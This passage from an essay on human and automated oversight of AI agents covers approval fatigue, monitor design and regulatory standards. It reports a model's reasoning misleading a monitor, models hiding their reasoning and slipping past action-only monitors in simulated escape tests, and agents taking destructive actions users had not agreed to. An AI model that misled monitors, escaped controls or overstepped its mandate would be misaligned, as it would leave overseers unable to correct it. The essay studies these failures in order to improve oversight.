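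Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part but not what it was measuring. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer.

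The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the owner of a real customer database. Anthropic also looked at real sessions flagged by its safety systems, and found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain except by people getting tired of the requests.

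People were more critical when Claude showed them a plan for the whole job, and they rejected 39% of these plans. Many of the rejections probably had nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people pay more attention to a few important decisions than to many small ones. An overseer may be more useful approving the schedule of valve tests than approving every command in each test.

In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, a model reviews the agent's riskier actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning, so the reasoning can't influence whether it approves an action. This is a sensible precaution because Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor in Anthropic's security tests.

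An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Deciding what a request covers takes the kind of judgement that Hart thought no drafter could eliminate.

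Anthropic still recommends that a person review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This is good advice if the reviewer sees five commands in an afternoon, but a reviewer who sees fifty may catch very little.

### Who calls the overseer?

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, published draft advice on AI. In several of its examples, people step in only when the AI reports low confidence or when software detects that a customer is frustrated. In *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the board, Shankar S points out that nobody is called in if the AI is confident and wrong.

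Shankar, a governance adviser, proposes checking that three things are independent of the AI: what triggers the overseer's attention, the information the overseer sees, and the means of stopping the system. If they aren't, the company should treat the oversight arrangement as part of the system and make up for the missing independence another way.

At the storage tank, a rag could make the sensor read a steady 40%. The reading would look normal, so the agent wouldn't call anyone. A separate float switch that rings a bell when the tank is nearly full would be an independent trigger. But if the technician looks at the agent's screen, it will still show 40%. And if the only way to close the valve is through the agent's software, the third check fails as well. A gauge on the side of the tank and a hand-operated valve would solve both problems.

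The proposal is one adviser's opinion, but it fits the AM-Bench finding that agents rarely ask about limits missing from their instructions. Requests from the AI are still useful as an extra trigger. Waymo's cars requested help too often during the power cut, and an independent alarm wouldn't have shortened the queue of requests. Article 14 requires none of Shankar's three kinds of independence, and the company that built the AI can supply all the oversight measures.

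Companies increasingly use a second AI to monitor the first, but this is getting harder too. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models more often solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The underlying research, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

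This matters for auto mode, which relies mainly on a model that watches actions. But AISI's models were trying to get out, while most of the failures auto mode is built to catch come from an agent going too far to finish its task.

Reed and colleagues think that oversight will have to happen while the agent is working and that only automation can do this properly. They cite a review for Britain's financial regulator that recommended using AI agents for supervision. If they are right, the human overseer in Article 14 will depend on AI monitors to decide what deserves attention, and Shankar's test will apply to the monitors as well.

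### Rules for work without an operator

Some standards assume there is no human operator. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for autonomous products. It covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so unlike ISO 26262, it can't rely on a driver's response.

UL 4600 requires a safety case instead. It gives developers long lists of things to consider, including passengers, pedestrians and mechanics, and an independent assessor checks whether the safety case covers them. It doesn't set a number of test miles or a pass mark. Developers must also choose measurements that show whether the safety case still holds once the vehicles are on the road. For the tank, that would mean writing down "the sensor housing is clear" as an assumption and finding a way to check it every month.

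This is the most direct attempt to write down what the operator used to contribute. But the lists contain only what experts have thought of, and Nimrod shows that people can complete a safety case without thinking. Measurements from the road help with both problems because they can contradict an argument that everyone has approved.

In 2023, an International Maritime Organization working group preparing a code for autonomous ships agreed that every such ship should have a human master, however autonomous it is. The master may not need to be on board but must be able to intervene when necessary. The organisation scheduled a voluntary version of the code for adoption in May 2026 and planned for a mandatory version to take effect in 2032.

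This keeps responsibility clear, as the ISM Code does, but a master on shore can't smell smoke or feel an engine running roughly. The master's information comes through the ship's sensors and a communications link, so it isn't fully independent of the system. If one person looked after several ships, a storm could also produce a queue like the one Waymo's staff faced.

The EU's draft guidance on AI in medicine manufacturing, Annex 22 to its good manufacturing practice rules, takes the strictest approach. The draft, which the European Commission published for consultation in July 2025, would exclude generative AI and large language models from critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would also exclude models that keep learning while in use and models that can give different outputs for the same input. For less critical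 work, qualified staff would remain responsible for checking that a language model's output is suitable.

With a ban, nobody has to assess whether an agent has good judgement. But a ban also rules out agents that might do the work better than tired people, and it requires a clear line between critical and non-critical work. Drafting a cleaning procedure may look non-critical, but a step missing from the draft could let one medicine contaminate the next.

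### What prEN 18286 asks of agent providers

European committees are also drafting a quality management standard for the AI Act, prEN 18286. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that its public consultation finished in January 2026 and that the standards bodies aimed to complete the group of standards it belongs to by the end of that year.

The draft puts into practice Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have written procedures for designing, testing and changing their systems, managing data and risks, monitoring the systems after sale and reporting serious incidents. Providers must also set out what managers and other staff are responsible for. Unlike ISO 9001, which requires a company to control its work in general, the draft requires it to control a particular AI product in ways the law prescribes.

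Under the Act and the draft standards, the requirements for an agent depend on its use, since agents aren't a separate category. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, so its provider would need the full quality system. Nannini and colleagues don't list ordinary programming agents as high-risk, although other laws may apply if code from those agents ends up in a product. The firm selling the agent that wrote the valve software might therefore never need to follow prEN 18286 for that agent.

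The duty to control changes is particularly hard to meet with agents. A provider can test a new version of an ordinary program before releasing it, but an agent's behaviour can shift after release as it accumulates memories or gets new tools. Under the Act, a change that the provider didn't plan for can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour drifts.

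They advise starting with an inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the valve test, this inventory would not include looking inside the sensor housing, so the company would also need to list what the technician did.

Reed and colleagues complain that detailed process rules like the Act's tend to become box-ticking. They also point out that better monitoring produces more evidence against the company that does it, so some companies may prefer not to know.

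### At least as good as a person?

Another option is to judge the AI by the standard that already applies to people. This is fairly easy when the law requires a particular outcome. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The data protection regulator rejected this argument because the authority had chosen to use the system and act on its output.

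Open-ended duties such as "reasonable care" are harder to apply to an AI, because judges usually imagine themselves in the person's position and ask what they would have done, which they can't do for an AI. Reed and colleagues propose that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. People in the same profession could then judge its work, as doctors already judge doctors, and the public would face a level of risk it already accepts. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly aims for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

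The "careful and competent" standard is much higher than one based on how people actually perform. The testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so a check that missed four out of five would meet a standard based on their results. A careful and competent programmer would catch far more, but nobody has measured how many.

Reed and colleagues rely on judgement by peers because they recognise that most human work has no agreed measure of performance. This works for a decision that someone can review afterwards. For example, an experienced technician could read an agent's test report and say whether its conclusions were reasonable. But the rags would not appear in that report or on the old paper forms.

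Annex 22 poses the same difficulty in a stricter form. As drafted, it would require an AI model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer would have to measure how well people do the work before replacing them. The tank's owner could put a marked rag in the housing before some of the tests and count how often the technician reports it. If the technician finds nine out of ten, the agent and any inspections that go with it should together find at least that many.

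Two groups of sites can also have the same average accident rate but very different risks. Suppose 1,000 sites each have a 1% chance of a tank overflow every year, an average of ten a year. If the sites have different technicians who make unrelated mistakes, most years will have about ten overflows. If they all use copies of one agent with the same rare flaw, there could be 99 years without an overflow and one in which all 1,000 tanks overflow. The agent performs as well as a person at every site, but fire services could cope with ten overflows and not with 1,000. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models may behave alike, particularly in finance, but a standard that covers one situation at a time wouldn't reveal this.

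The standard can be too strict as well. Reed and colleagues suggest that society might accept an AI that diagnoses slightly less accurately than the average specialist if specialists are scarce and patients would get an answer much sooner.

### Should people face the same scrutiny?

In *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, Hardoon (2026) objects to treating people as the safe part of the system. Hardoon, formerly chief data officer of Singapore's financial regulator, compares AI agents and human staff in a call centre. Companies want full transcripts, constant monitoring and an off switch for the AI, but check staff mainly through occasional samples and a supervisor's opinion. Hardoon would judge both by the same measurable standards and accept real-time monitoring of human fatigue, like the drowsiness detection already in some cars.

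The evidence on approvals supports part of this. A company that relies on human reviewers should know how many dangerous commands they catch. Similarly, Annex 22 would require manufacturers to monitor a reviewer's training and performance, as they do for other manual work, when that person's review compensates for lighter testing of an AI model.

Constant measurement can stop people from speaking up, a problem that doesn't arise with software. This is why aviation protects voluntary hazard reports. If the technician expects every irregularity to affect a performance score, they may pocket some rags instead of reporting them. Testing reviewers with planted errors but keeping the results out of their pay reviews would avoid much of this problem.

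AI can also check people's work. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) criticises a study that called AI models unsafe for laboratories because none identified more than 70% of hazards. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards, an AI spots 70%, and they miss hazards independently, together they miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3), compared with 20% for the researcher alone. On a night shift, the researcher might miss 50%, and adding the AI would reduce that to 15%.

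These are illustrations, not measurements, and they assume that the researcher is just as careful when working with the AI. But the researcher's detection rate would have to fall from 80% to about 33% before the pair missed as many hazards as the researcher did alone. Siddique's advice to have people work first and the AI look for gaps afterwards would help prevent such a fall.

Anthropic's study provides real figures for a similar combination. The totals it reports imply these results for the 1,053 dangerous commands:

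| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the person and auto mode would have missed 110 dangerous commands, close to the 100 expected if their errors were independent. But the person added little to auto mode on this task. Auto mode alone caught 89.0% of the commands and the person alone caught 13.6%, while the two together would have caught 89.6%. The commands were clearly dangerous as written, however, and the study didn't test whether either would notice a hazard that appeared in neither the command nor the conversation, such as a rag in a sensor housing.

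Radpour regards false alarms as a nuisance and missed hazards as the real danger. That is usually right in a single case, but false alarms add up, and Uber delayed its car's reaction because of them. If an AI checking people in a laboratory interrupts them forty times a day, they may soon stop listening to it.
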